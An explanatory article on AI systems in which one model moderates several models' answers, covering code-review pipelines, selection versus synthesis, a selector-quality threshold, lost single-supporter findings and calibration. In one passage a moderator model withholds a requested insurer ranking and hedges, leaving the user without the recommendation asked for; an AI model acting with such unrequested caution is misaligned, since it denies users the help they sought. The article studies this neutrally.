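# Using one language model to moderate the outputs of several: calibration and blind spots

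## Panels of models and the model that moderates them

Some AI systems put the same question to several language models and have another model turn their answers into a single result. Programmers use them to check code, office workers use them for research reports, and doctors have tried them on eye disease. In many of these systems, the user reads only what the last model wrote.

Code review is a good place to see a panel of models at work. Before a programmer's change goes into a shared program, someone else checks it for mistakes, and companies now have models do much of this checking. Comfy's *How we got four rival AI labs to fight over our code reviews*, a post from the company behind the image-generation tool ComfyUI, describes an arrangement from mid-2026. Four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot, each review a change twice. One change connected the product to two outside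 image-editing services. Only Anthropic's Claude reported that one service accepts a single image where the new code allowed several, so some requests would fail with a confusing error. Only OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex reported that the code dropped a content-moderation setting, so a customer who had turned the safety filter up would have got the default.

The programmer does not see the eight reviews directly. They go to one more model, a version of Claude Opus, which reads the changed files, marks each finding as verified, as older than the change, or as a false alarm, and posts ten findings at most. Whether a bug that only one reviewer found reaches the programmer depends on that model. (Comfy has no labelled set of bugs to test the system on, so the post is evidence that such splits happen, and no evidence of how often the last model resolves them correctly.)

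### Terms

The models that answer independently form the *panel*, and each of them is a *panel member*. The *moderator* is the single model that reads their answers and produces the final result; developers also call it an aggregator, chairman, judge or coordinator. If $x$ is the question and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the panel's answers, the result is

$$y = M(x, a_1, \dots, a_n)$$

where $M$ is the moderator. At Comfy, $x$ is the code change, each $a_i$ is a list of suspected bugs, and $y$ is the comment the programmer reads. The panel's answers affect $y$ only through $M$.

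In *selection*, the moderator returns one of the panel's answers unchanged, so $y$ is one of the $a_i$. The code editor Cursor added a selection feature in version 2.2. Several agents attempt the same programming task, and a judge picks a winner and explains the choice in a comment. In *synthesis*, the moderator writes a new answer. Comfy's judge does this, though much of its work is selecting individual findings.

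The choice between them sets the range of possible results. If $q$ stands for the quality of an answer, selection guarantees

$$\min_i q(a_i) \le q(y) \le \max_i q(a_i)$$

because the result is always something a panel member wrote. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) makes the point about the upper limit: selection can at best recover the best candidate, while synthesis can produce a correct answer that no candidate contained. Synthesis loses the lower limit as well. A moderator that writes freely can introduce a mistake that nobody on the panel made.

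Either way the moderator does *reference-free judging*, which means judging an answer without a known correct one to compare it with, since a known answer would make the panel unnecessary. *SWR-Bench* (2025), a collection of real code changes with known problems, includes an experiment that suggests how much harder this is than judging with a reference. Human experts chose the better of two review reports in 1,000 pairs. A Gemini model that checked each report against the list of known problems agreed with the experts at 52.8 to 62.0 on Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. This was about as well as the experts agreed with one another. When the same model instead gave each report a mark from 1 to 10, agreement fell to between 31.0 and 44.9. Some of that gap probably arises because checking a report against a list is easier than grading it as a whole,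 but a moderator has no such list.

### Votes, routers and panels of judges

A vote also turns many answers into one, but it uses a fixed rule, usually to return the most frequent answer. The rule does not take the question into account, and it counts a well-argued answer the same as a careless one. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes how voting amplifies the error when the correct answer is in the minority. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, add that weighting votes equally ignores differences in ability between models and the correlation between their answers. A majority rule would have discarded both of Comfy's image-editing bugs.

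Fixed rules don't have to discard findings, though. *The Star Chamber*, published on Mozilla.ai's blog in February 2026, describes a tool in which several models review code and a program, rather than a moderator model, groups their findings by whether all the models, two or more, or only one reported them. The developer sees every finding and decides what to do. The two Comfy bugs would have been listed as single observations, with a note that such findings may be specialised insights or noise.

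A router picks the model that seems best suited to a question before any model answers, and the other models never run. Software can combine routing with a panel of models. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* (2026) describes a panel mode added to an existing router, in which several models answer at once, a judge model analyses their disagreements, and a final call writes the response.

In a panel of judges, several models evaluate the same answer and a rule such as an average combines their scores, so no single model decides the result. Some moderated systems include a panel as an intermediate step, which is easy to mistake for a check on the moderator.

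### How working systems do it

Much of this descends from *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which arranged models in layers. Every model in the first layer answers the question. Every model in the next layer receives the question and all of those answers and writes a new answer, and in the last layer a single model writes the text that the user gets. The paper calls the models that supply answers proposers and the models that combine them aggregators. An aggregator needs no special training, only the "Aggregate-and-Synthesize" prompt. This contains an instruction to write one high-quality response without simply replicating the material received, and a warning that some of that material "may be biased or incorrect". The prompt contains no method for finding out which material is incorrect, so the aggregator has to work that out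 itself.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the same six proposers and changed the aggregator, which moved the panel's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 41.5% with the weakest aggregator to 61.3% with the strongest. In this test, a GPT-4-based evaluator compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model. One of the six proposers, WizardLM 8x22B, scored 51.3% alone, higher than the panel scored with three of the six aggregators. WizardLM was also the most useful proposer but only a middling aggregator, so skill at answering did not carry over neatly to skill at moderating. These models are old, and the scores measure another language model's preferences rather than correctness.

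Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the idea popular with LLM Council, a small program he released in November 2025. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) reproduces his description. According to VentureBeat, the default version sends the user's question to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. Each model then receives the other models' answers with the names removed and ranks them for accuracy and insight. A "chairman", by default Gemini 3, receives the question, the answers and the rankings, and writes the reply. The models act as a panel of judges when they rank the answers, but the chairman doesn't have to follow their rankings and can base its reply on an answer that every other model ranked last. In the default version, the chairman also comes from the same model family as one of the models whose answers it weighs.

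The same three stages appear in medicine. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), four models each wrote a diagnosis and a treatment plan for a patient described in text, ranked all four anonymised responses (their own included), and passed everything to a chair to settle the answer. The researchers ran three such councils, each chaired by the member that ranked highest on LMSys Arena, a public leaderboard based on ordinary users' preferences between chatbot answers rather than on skill in ophthalmology.

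Other designs divide the moderator's work. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and Wang, 2026) has an analyst model organise three answers into structured notes, and a separate writer then works from the question and the notes. OpenRouter's *Fusion Router*, a commercial service with a panel of one to eight models, has a judge list agreements, contradictions and gaps without merging the answers. The user's chosen model then writes the final answer. By default the judge and the writer are the same model, so the design separates the steps more than the judgement. OpenRouter says a three-model panel costs four to five times as much as a single answer.

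Moderators have the most direct power in code review. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system that completed 131,246 reviews between 10 March and 9 April 2026. Up to seven specialist reviewers cover areas such as security, performance and documentation. A coordinator then merges duplicate findings, drops those that look speculative or false, and rates the severity of the rest, checking the source code when it is unsure. The system still approves an otherwise clean change with a single warning, but one critical finding blocks the change. Code with a real security hole can therefore go through if the coordinator labels the hole as a warning.

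Cloudflare's specialists are a panel only in a loose sense, because they answer different questions about the same change. The coordinator therefore has less evidence for judging each finding. Often only the security reviewer will report a security hole, and the documentation reviewer's silence is no evidence about whether the hole is real. Cloudflare reserves its most capable models for the coordinator for this sort of reason, saying it has the hardest job. The company also reports that engineers used the emergency override in only 0.6% of changes. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because engineers who would override a mistaken block have no reason to do so when a finding is lost before they see it.

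Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a similar product in which agents search for bugs in parallel, check them and rank them by severity. A human still decides whether to approve the code. According to Anthropic's help page, the checking step compares findings with how the code actually behaves. Code has an advantage over most subjects here, because the moderator can check findings this way even without an answer key.

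Large commercial assistants now offer panels as well. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a March 2026 post by a Microsoft employee, announced Council, a mode of the research agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a full report, and a judge model summarises where the two agree, where they diverge and what each contributes. According to Microsoft's help page, the feature is part of the company's early-access programme and users keep both full reports. A reader who doubts the summary can therefore check it against the originals, though that means reading two long reports. The same post announced Critique, which involves no panel because one model drafts and another revises. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched Model Council on 5 February 2026. *The Star Chamber* describes it as running Claude, GPT and Gemini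 in parallel, with a synthesiser model to resolve conflicts.

In other systems, all the models come from one maker. xAI's *Model Capabilities* documentation describes several Grok agents discussing a query before a "leader agent" presents the final answer. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* developer documentation describes a root agent that delegates work to subagents and synthesises what they return. One of OpenAI's code samples resembles the Cloudflare design. Three agents review a change for correctness, security and missing tests, with an instruction to reconcile conflicting findings into one prioritised review.

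### Why people accept a moderator

Many developers put a model in charge, even though a vote takes less compute and is easier to inspect, mainly because open-ended answers cannot simply be counted. Four models asked for a number may give 12, 12, 12 and 15, but if they are asked for a market analysis, they will write four different texts, each of which gets one vote. *PoTRE* (2026) calls exact-match voting "inherently ill-defined" for long-form professional work, since no two lines of reasoning are identical.

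Having a model pick one output avoids the counting problem but suits such tasks poorly. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared a moderator that writes a new answer with a variant that picks one attempt. The variant was competitive on some tasks but did much worse on research reports. The paper's explanation is that an attempt at a search task tends to be clearly right or wrong, whereas one attempt at a research report has the better sources and another the better analysis, so picking one loses the other's strength.

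To some extent, a program can break a long answer into smaller claims and count those. *The Star Chamber* makes every model report issues in fixed fields, with a file, a line number and a category, so that a program can match the reports mechanically. Most subjects have no line numbers, so in an automated system a model usually has to decide whether "the contract is probably void" and "a court might refuse to enforce it" are the same claim. The vote then still depends on a model's judgement, but less visibly.

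### One judgement for every answer

The drawback is that everything the panel finds has to pass through one model. Suppose the panel as a whole discovers a certain kind of bug with probability $c$, and the moderator keeps a true report of it with probability $k$. Leaving aside bugs that the moderator finds by itself, the programmer sees the bug with probability $ck$. With $c = 0.8$ and $k = 0.6$, that is 48%. Better reviewers might raise $c$ to 0.95 and the result to 57%, but even a perfect panel could only raise it to 60%. These numbers are invented, but any moderator that mostly filters and combines reviews imposes a ceiling of this kind. Reviewers from four rival labs may well have different weaknesses because they were trained differently, but the same moderator's weaknesses apply to all their reviews.

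The value of $k$ varies with how well the moderator tells correct answers from incorrect ones, its *calibration* (how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy), and how much it knows about the subject. A model may keep nearly every true finding about a popular programming language but drop half of those about a little-used framework, or judge an argument well in American law and the same argument badly in Estonian law. Its average score would barely reflect the difference if few test questions came from the weaker field. Yet developers mostly choose moderators by average strength. Cloudflare uses its top tier of models, and the ophthalmology councils used the leaders of a general chatbot ranking.

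## What the moderator keeps and what it loses

The share $k$ of true findings that a moderator keeps is a natural measure for bug reports, because each one either reaches the programmer or doesn't. Diagnoses and research reports vary in quality by degrees, so they need a different measure. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) proposes one. Some studies find that a panel of different models beats several answers from one good model, while others find the opposite, and the paper attributes this conflict to the quality of the moderator.

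### How good a selector has to be

Suppose a panel answers many questions and every answer has a quality score. Let $M$ be the average score of all the answers, which a moderator could reach by picking at random. Let $O$ be the average score of the best answer to each question, which only a perfect selector could reach. If the answers that the moderator picks score $Q$ on average, its *selector quality* is

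$$s = \frac{Q - M}{O - M}$$

A random picker has $s = 0$ and a perfect one has $s = 1$. Rearranging gives $Q = sO + (1-s)M$.

The user could also skip the panel and always ask its strongest member. If that model averages $B$, the panel is only worth running when $Q$ is greater than $B$, which happens when $s$ is above the threshold

$$s^* = \frac{B - M}{O - M}$$

In an invented example, three models average 70, 60 and 50, so $M = 60$. No model is best on every question, and the best answer to each question averages 80. The threshold is then $(70 - 60)/(80 - 60) = 0.5$. A moderator with $s = 0.8$ scores 76, which justifies the panel. A moderator with $s = 0.3$ scores 66, four points less than the strongest model alone. Both moderators beat the panel's average, so beating that average is not enough to justify a panel.

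Adding a fourth model that averages only 40 but is occasionally brilliant would lower $M$ to 55 and raise $O$ to 82. The better moderator's score would rise slightly, from 76 to 76.6, and the worse one's would drop from 66 to 63.1. Whether a weak but unusual model belongs on a panel therefore depends on the moderator.

The formula for $Q$ is just the definition of $s$ rearranged, so some value of $s$ will fit any result. It can make predictions if a moderator's $s$ stays about the same across panels, which is doubtful. Maryanskyy and colleagues also assume that several answers from the same model are too alike for a selector to choose between, and that synthesis has an $s$ of about zero because a moderator that blends all the answers isn't picking out the best one. Other groups' data cast doubt on both assumptions.

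### The 42-task experiment

Maryanskyy and colleagues tested selection and synthesis on 42 tasks, six each from coding, creative writing, ethics and policy, mathematics, reasoning, science and summarisation. The main panel was Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For selection, three other models (Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3p2) compared the answers in pairs to pick a winner. For synthesis, Claude Sonnet read all three answers and wrote a new one. They then measured how often judges preferred each result to a single answer from Claude Opus, with a rate of 0.5 meaning no difference.

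| Arrangement | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Three different models, selection | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Three answers from Claude Opus, selection | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Three different models, vote among themselves | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Three different models, synthesis | 0.179 | 0.312 |

The original figures have an obvious problem, which is that the three models that picked the winning answers also graded them. Maryanskyy and colleagues therefore repeated the grading with models that had taken no part in the selection. One of the three new judges called 99.6% of its comparisons a tie, so the independent figures rest on two. Selection still came out ahead of synthesis, but the gap between them fell from 0.631 to 0.299. (The paper describes the win rates as shrinking by 53 to 67%. That range fits the gaps between arrangements. The win rates themselves moved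 less.)

Even 0.611 is evidence that selection from a mixed panel can beat one answer from a strong model. It is weaker evidence about a single moderator, because three models selected the answers and only one synthesized them. The selected answers won about 96% of the time by Claude Sonnet's grading and about 60% by DeepSeek's, so a system that relied on either judge alone might have behaved quite differently.

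### A moderator that outperforms itself

Results for synthesis were less discouraging in a test with newer models. Wu and colleagues ran Standard Council, their analyst-and-writer design, on 100 research tasks from the DRACO benchmark, without giving the models access to search. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 formed the panel, and Grok 4.6 did all the moderating. A DeepSeek model graded every final answer against 16 to 77 criteria for that task, which covered points such as particular facts and citation quality.

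Grok scored 50.19 when it answered the questions alone, 69.12 when it wrote one answer from the panel's three (direct synthesis), and 70.98 with Standard Council's two stages. A moderator can therefore score about 20 points higher than it does alone. Some of that gain may come from length, because Grok's solo answers averaged 2,277 words against 4,101 for direct synthesis, and a shorter answer has fewer chances to meet a long list of criteria.

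The comparison with the panel is less flattering. Gemini scored 62.65, GPT 64.81 and Claude 70.52. The council's lead over Claude was 0.47 points, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to 1.61, and each of them won 49 tasks. A user who knew in advance that Claude was the strongest member could have asked it alone and done about as well. (Not knowing which model is strongest is a decent reason to use a panel, but a small trial would usually settle that more cheaply.)

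These figures are enough to work out the threshold, $s^*$. The panel averaged 65.99, and picking the highest-scoring answer to each task after the fact would have given 72.35, which makes $s^*$ about 0.71. The two-stage council comes out at about 0.78 and direct synthesis at about 0.49. These numbers are rough, partly because the best of three imperfect grades tends to be too high, and partly because synthesis isn't confined to the panel's range (the council beat all three panel members on 42 of the tasks). But they show why the council gained so little over Claude. Claude was well ahead of the other two and within two points of perfect selection, so the moderator had to be very good just to break even.

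*PoTRE*, by contrast, uses a panel of four different reasoning procedures run on the same underlying model, such as a debate between a proposer and a critic, or a plan that the model then carries out. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, the moderator selects one of the four answers. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the underlying model, the procedures scored between 40.72% and 48.40%, at least one of them was right on 55.96% of questions, and the moderator reached 49.92%. This gives $s \approx 0.43$, against a threshold of 0.29. PoTRE's moderator had a lower $s$ than either version of Grok's, yet it beat the best panel member more clearly. A mediocre selector was enough because the four procedures were closer in strength and often failed on different questions.

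The two-stage council beat direct synthesis by 1.87 points overall (interval 0.33 to 3.48), using about three times as much output text, but this lead is less certain than it looks. Grok's provider attached one version label to all the council's answers and to only 68 of the direct ones. On those 68 tasks, direct synthesis was better by 1.69 points (0.62 to 2.80). The council's overall lead therefore comes entirely from the other 32 tasks, where the direct answers had a different label. Calculated from the totals, the council's lead on those tasks was about nine points, and it won 29 of them.

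The labels don't show whether the underlying model had changed, and Wu and colleagues split the tasks this way only after the fact. Still, the apparent benefit of careful analysis could come from a difference between two versions of the moderator. The study used only Grok as the moderator, so it can't separate the effect of the design from that of the model running it.

### Findings that only one model made

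An average score doesn't show what the moderator discarded, so Wu and colleagues counted how many panel members had met each desirable criterion, then checked whether the final answer met it too.

| Panel members that met the criterion | Criteria | Kept by the two-stage council | Kept by direct synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1,585 | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| Two | 582 | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| One | 419 | 51.1% | 43.7% |

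So $k$ depends heavily on how many models support a point. The council missed 302 criteria that at least one panel member had met, and 205 of these had only one supporter. This happened even though the analyst was told to keep useful unique contributions and not to treat agreement as proof. The moderator also added very little of its own, with the council meeting 21 of the 933 criteria that no panel member met.

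Some of the loss may be noise in the grading. A criterion with one supporter is more likely to be a borderline case that the judge happened to mark generously, and such cases would often fail a second grading whatever the moderator did. A stricter standard for meeting a criterion gave much the same pattern, with 54.9% of single-supporter criteria kept. More importantly, the count covers only content that the answer was supposed to have, so a moderator that repeated every isolated claim, true or false, would get a perfect score. Dropping isolated claims is partly what a moderator is for, and the table doesn't count the false ones that Grok was right to drop.

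One task shows a moderator dropping content out of caution. The question was about insurance for investigative journalists in the Balkans, and the three panel members scored 57.5, 61.0 and 65.8. The analyst withheld a ranking of insurers because nobody had compared the wording of their policies. The final answer gave conditional advice on how to buy a policy, with repeated doubts about whether the stated €15,000 budget would cover a full package. It scored 57.4, below every panel member. Gemini and Claude both got full marks for dealing with the budget, and the council got one out of four.

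The moderator may not have been wrong to hedge. None of the models could look up a policy, so a confident ranking may have been little more than a guess, and answers score higher under the criteria when they commit to a position. But the user had asked for a recommendation, and the hedged answer gave them no way to know that two panel members had fully addressed cost.

The same habit helped on another task, about New Zealand's structural steel market. Only GPT supplied a table of employment estimates, while Claude explained how to use other evidence where official figures were missing. The analyst told the writer to present GPT's table as a rough range rather than as official data, which made it more useful. The final answer scored 88.1, against 81.7 for the best panel member.

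PoTRE's questions each have one correct answer, so losses are easier to count. The experimenters collected the cases where at least one of the four procedures was right but a wrong answer had more votes. A majority vote gets all of these wrong by definition. The moderator picked the correct answer in 41% of them with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33% with Gemini 3 Flash, 30% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 22% with DeepSeek V3.2. Changing the prompt made only a modest difference, as the three versions tested on Gemini 3 Flash picked the correct answer in 25% to 34% of these cases.

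This is an advantage over voting, but the moderator still lost most of the outvoted correct answers. PoTRE reports the recoveries as a net gain of just over two percentage points. That figure is the number of recoveries divided by the number of questions, so it doesn't subtract any correct majorities that the moderator overturned.

The results for Gemini 3 Flash also show how the moderator copes as disagreement grows.

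| Different answers among the four | Questions | Correct answer present | Moderator correct | Share of available correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,217 | 52.6% | 52.4% | almost all |
| Two | 718 | 52.6% | 35.9% | 68% |
| Three | 321 | 38.6% | 23.4% | 61% |
| Four | 208 | 20.7% | 5.8% | 28% |

When all four answers differ and one is correct, the moderator picks the correct one 28% of the time, compared with 25% for picking at random. PoTRE attributes this small gain to the moderator's reliance on weighing a minority argument against a majority one, which it can't do when every answer is different. Another possibility is that the underlying model, which both wrote and judged the answers, understands these questions least. Either way, $s$ is not a fixed property of the moderator, because it falls to almost nothing on the questions where the panel is most divided and a user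 would most like help.

Giving the moderator more evidence doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, the panel is eight attempts by one model at a long search task, and the moderator can look through the full record of each attempt as well as its final answer. The paper examines 19 cases on questions from Humanity's Last Exam where the moderator failed even though at least one attempt was right. In 13 of them, the moderator found the right evidence but misread or ignored it, and in only two did it fail because it never found the evidence.

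### Does mixing models help?

The dispute that Maryanskyy and colleagues set out to settle began with *Mixture-of-Agents*, in which Wang and colleagues compared six answers from six models with six from a single model, using the same moderator for both. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the mixed panel scored 61.3% and the single-model panel scored 56.7%. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with the same six models and moderator and got the opposite result. Their mixed panel scored 59.1%, while six answers from one model, an arrangement they call Self-MoA, scored 65.7%.

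Much of the disagreement seems to result from which single model each team used. Li and colleagues used WizardLM, the strongest of the six. Wang and colleagues don't name theirs in that comparison, but its score of 56.7% matches the figure in another of their tables for answers supplied by Qwen1.5-110B, a weaker model. That table also gives 63.8% for answers supplied by WizardLM, which is higher than the score of their mixed panel. If both tables describe the same set-up, as the matching figures suggest, the original data already contained the Self-MoA result.

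Li and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of quality from that of diversity. They built more than 70 panels out of three small models that specialised in general knowledge, code and mathematics, and fitted the equation

$$t = \alpha q + \beta d + \gamma$$

where $t$ is the moderated score, $q$ is the average accuracy of the panel and $d$ measures how much its answers differ. With $q$ and $d$ on a common scale, $\alpha$ was between 2.6 and 4.7 points on the three subjects and $\beta$ was between 1.4 and 2.8. Diversity helped on every subject, but quality helped more, and adding different models often means adding worse ones.

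The paper's other results fit this. On a general-knowledge test, adding a second model to 30 combined answers from one model raised accuracy by around 2 points when the second was about equally strong, and lowered it by more than 1.5 points when it was 5% weaker. When a test combined all three subjects, mixed panels beat repeated answers from the best all-round model by only 0.17 and 0.35 points. All these results come from models released in 2024, most of them small, with a moderator that writes a new answer. They give good reason to compare any panel with repeated answers from its best member, but they don't reliably show how much a current mixed panel would gain.

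Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that Li's moderator fell below the threshold $s^*$ while Wang's rose above it through repeated rounds of synthesis. That can't account for the figures here, because both teams used the same two-layer arrangement with a single final synthesis.

The Self-MoA result also counts against the assumption that several answers from one model are too similar to help a moderator. WizardLM scored 53.1% alone and 65.7% when the moderator combined six of its answers. Answers can also vary widely on long search tasks. *Agentic Aggregation* reports that GLM-4.7-Flash, a fairly small model, answered 27% of questions correctly in a single attempt at one web-browsing test, while at least one of eight attempts was correct on 59%. The assumption held for the three Claude Opus answers in the 42-task experiment, where independent judges called every comparison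 a tie. It probably holds for some models and tasks and fails badly for others.

### Choosing an answer or writing a new one

Maryanskyy and colleagues draw the rule "Select, don't synthesize" from their experiment, in which selection beat synthesis on all 42 tasks. Wang and colleagues had earlier had the same Qwen model either pick one of the six answers or write a new one, and writing a new one did significantly better. Maryanskyy and colleagues incorrectly state that neither Wang's team nor Li's had varied the method of aggregation.

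Direct synthesis also beat random selection in the Standard Council, scoring 69.12 where a random pick from the panel would have scored about 66. Wu and colleagues didn't have Grok select an answer, so we can't tell from their study whether synthesis or selection is better. Perfect selection, which no real moderator achieves, would have beaten the council by 1.36 points.

The most direct test is the comparison in *Agentic Aggregation* described earlier, in which selection worked well on some tasks but not on research reports. A cruder form of selection, picking the attempt with the highest reported confidence, showed the same split. With GLM-4.7-Flash, it raised the score on the web-browsing test from 27.4 to 51.3, close to the 56.0 that synthesis achieved. On hard medical questions with long answers, it raised the score only from 8.7 to 9.9, while synthesis reached 28.0. The moderator sometimes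 wrote a correct answer even when all eight attempts were wrong.

Synthesis probably did so badly in the 42-task experiment partly because Claude Sonnet was rewriting the work of stronger models, and the judges compared its text with an original by Claude Opus. Selection passes on the stronger model's writing unchanged. The measure probably matters too. A win rate counts a slightly worse answer as a complete loss, whereas under DRACO's criteria an answer earns credit for each item it contains, which favours long, inclusive answers. The type of task can't be the whole explanation, since selection won in every category, including summarisation. But a general rule against synthesis would be much too broad, because the experiment used one synthesising model in a single round.

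For minority answers, the choice between selection and synthesis depends on whether the answer can be split up. If the panel gives four different numbers, the moderator has to choose one, and synthesis doesn't really avoid that. A research report or a code review can be split up, and selecting one of three reports discards everything that appeared only in the other two. A random choice would keep a third of the points that appeared in one report and two thirds of those that appeared in two. Grok's direct synthesis kept 44% and 80%, and the two-stage council kept 51% and 86%. A skilled selector would do better than random, because better reports tend to contain more of the unique points, but it would still lose every good point found only in the reports it rejected. It would keep everything that all three reports agreed on, whereas synthesis lost between 1% and 3% of those points.

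## How the moderator's miscalibration reaches the final answer

A moderator can keep the right points and still misstate how sure a reader should be of them. Some systems give their confidence as a number, such as "90% confident", but more often they express it through wording or a label. They might call a finding "verified" or a diagnosis "likely", or give a security hole a warning instead of a critical rating. Readers use these signals to decide what to check for themselves. The moderator's confidence also affects which findings readers see, since a moderator that drops doubtful findings will drop the true ones that it underrates.

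### Calibration and its measures

A forecaster is calibrated if about 80% of the claims to which it assigns a probability of 80% are true, and the same holds for every other probability it assigns. In this invented example, three moderators score the same ten claims, five of which are true.

| | Moderator A | Moderator B | Moderator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for a group of five claims, four of them true | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
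| Score for a group of five claims, one of them true | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.295 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.258 | 0.250 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

To find the *expected calibration error* (ECE), one sorts the forecasts into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its claims that are true. With $n$ forecasts in groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

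$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Moderator B is off by 0.19 on one group and 0.40 on the other, which averages to 0.295. The results below give ECE multiplied by 100, a common convention. ECE has no sign, so it can't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. It also varies with the width of the groups, as Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues note in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025).

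The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower is better. If a claim has probability $b$ of being true on the available evidence and the moderator gives it $q$, the expected score is

$$b(1-b) + (q-b)^2$$

The term $b(1-b)$ is the unavoidable uncertainty that remains given the evidence, and $(q-b)^2$ is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. Moderator A's score of 0.16 comes entirely from the first term. Moderator B's score is the same 0.16 plus a penalty of about 0.098.

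AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.5. Moderator C is perfectly calibrated on these claims, but its scores don't separate the true ones from the false ones.

Moderators A and B have the same AUROC because B's scores are a strictly increasing function $g$ of A's. Since $g(s_i) > g(s_j)$ exactly when $s_i > s_j$, the ranking stays the same however badly $g$ distorts the probabilities. An increasing function can also correct miscalibrated scores without changing their ranking. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured confidence in the winning answer as the share of the panel that backed it. Fitting an increasing curve to labelled cases (Platt scaling) cut the average ECE from 18.0 to 8.2 and left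 the AUROC at 0.728.

The effect of the distortion depends on what the moderator does with its scores. If it only picks the highest-scoring answer, A and B will make the same choice. If it posts every finding that scores above 0.5, A posts five findings, four of them true, and B posts all ten. A distortion that varies by subject does more damage, because no single increasing function describes it. A moderator that is overconfident about law but well calibrated about code could rank a false legal point above a real bug.

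### Why calibrated members don't guarantee a calibrated result

Suppose every member of a panel is perfectly calibrated. The argument that the final answer may still be badly calibrated has three premises:

1. The final confidence is the moderator's own function of the question and the panel's answers.
2. Nobody has fitted that function to this panel's record, meaning how often its answers, agreements and disagreements have turned out to be right.
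3. Nothing corrects the confidence afterwards.

If all three hold, the panel's good calibration does not reliably reach the user. A moderator might still happen to weigh a particular panel well, and the final answer need not be exactly as miscalibrated as the moderator is when it works alone.

When the moderator selects one panel member's answer, it passes on the confidence that member stated instead of forming its own. Even if that confidence is right on average, the figure still comes out wrong because it takes no account of the other members' answers. Suppose one member answers yes with 90% confidence and another answers no with 80%. Both are calibrated, their errors are independent, and the odds were even beforehand. The evidence is 9 to 1 for yes and 4 to 1 against, so the odds on yes are 9 to 4, or 69%, but a moderator that selects the yes tells the user 90%. If both members had said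 yes, the odds would have been 36 to 1, or 97%, and the same 90% would have been too low.

The premise fails when a program computes the confidence outside the moderator, for example from the panel's agreement. Huang and colleagues studied panels that had no moderator and settled answers by vote, and found that the vote share could be too low or too high as a measure of confidence. It was too low when models worked independently on school mathematics problems. Wrong answers tend to scatter, so if four models out of ten agree and the other six all give different answers, the shared answer is probably more than 40% likely to be right. The vote share was too high on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, when the models answered in a chain and could influence one another. Computing confidence outside the moderator therefore removes the moderator's miscalibration but can introduce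 another kind.

Most moderated systems probably satisfy the premise about fitting. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) notes that existing methods estimate one model's confidence in one response, not the confidence of a final answer that several models produced together. Its own method combines the confidence of two debating models on a log-odds scale, and it improved discrimination in all twelve of the paper's comparisons. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) goes further with MASCAL, which uses reinforcement learning to train each agent to attach a calibrated probability to its report. The downstream agent learns to use those probabilities and to give a calibrated one for the final answer. Such a system doesn't satisfy the premise. But a developer who rents a commercial model as the moderator usually can't train it this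 way, and a fit to one panel's record may no longer hold after a panel member is replaced.

Errors can also be corrected later. A programmer can run the code, a reader can compare a summary with the original reports, and a developer can add a check on the moderator's reasoning. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) presents such a check for single judges, which looks for signs of trouble such as steps that contradict the verdict. On three criteria, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the check flagged 18% to 23% of verdicts for human review and caught 71% to 88% of the errors. It can't catch errors backed by coherent reasoning, though, and on one fact-checking test the reasoning for 59% of the errors largely agreed with the mistaken verdict. None of these corrections can recover a true finding that the moderator has dropped unless someone goes back to the panel's answers.

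### Counting the same evidence twice

How far agreement should raise the final confidence depends on why the panel members agree. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and three members each support it with a calibrated 0.8. A probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1, so each member is four times as likely to give this support if the claim is true as if it is false. If the members' errors are independent, the moderator should multiply:

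$$4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64 \text{ to } 1, \quad \text{a probability of } \tfrac{64}{65} \approx 0.985$$

If the three members repeat one another, perhaps because they all relied on the same web page, the second and third add no evidence and the probability that the claim is correct stays at 0.8. A moderator that gives 0.985 leads the user to expect one error in 65 such claims, but the actual rate is one in five, thirteen times as high.

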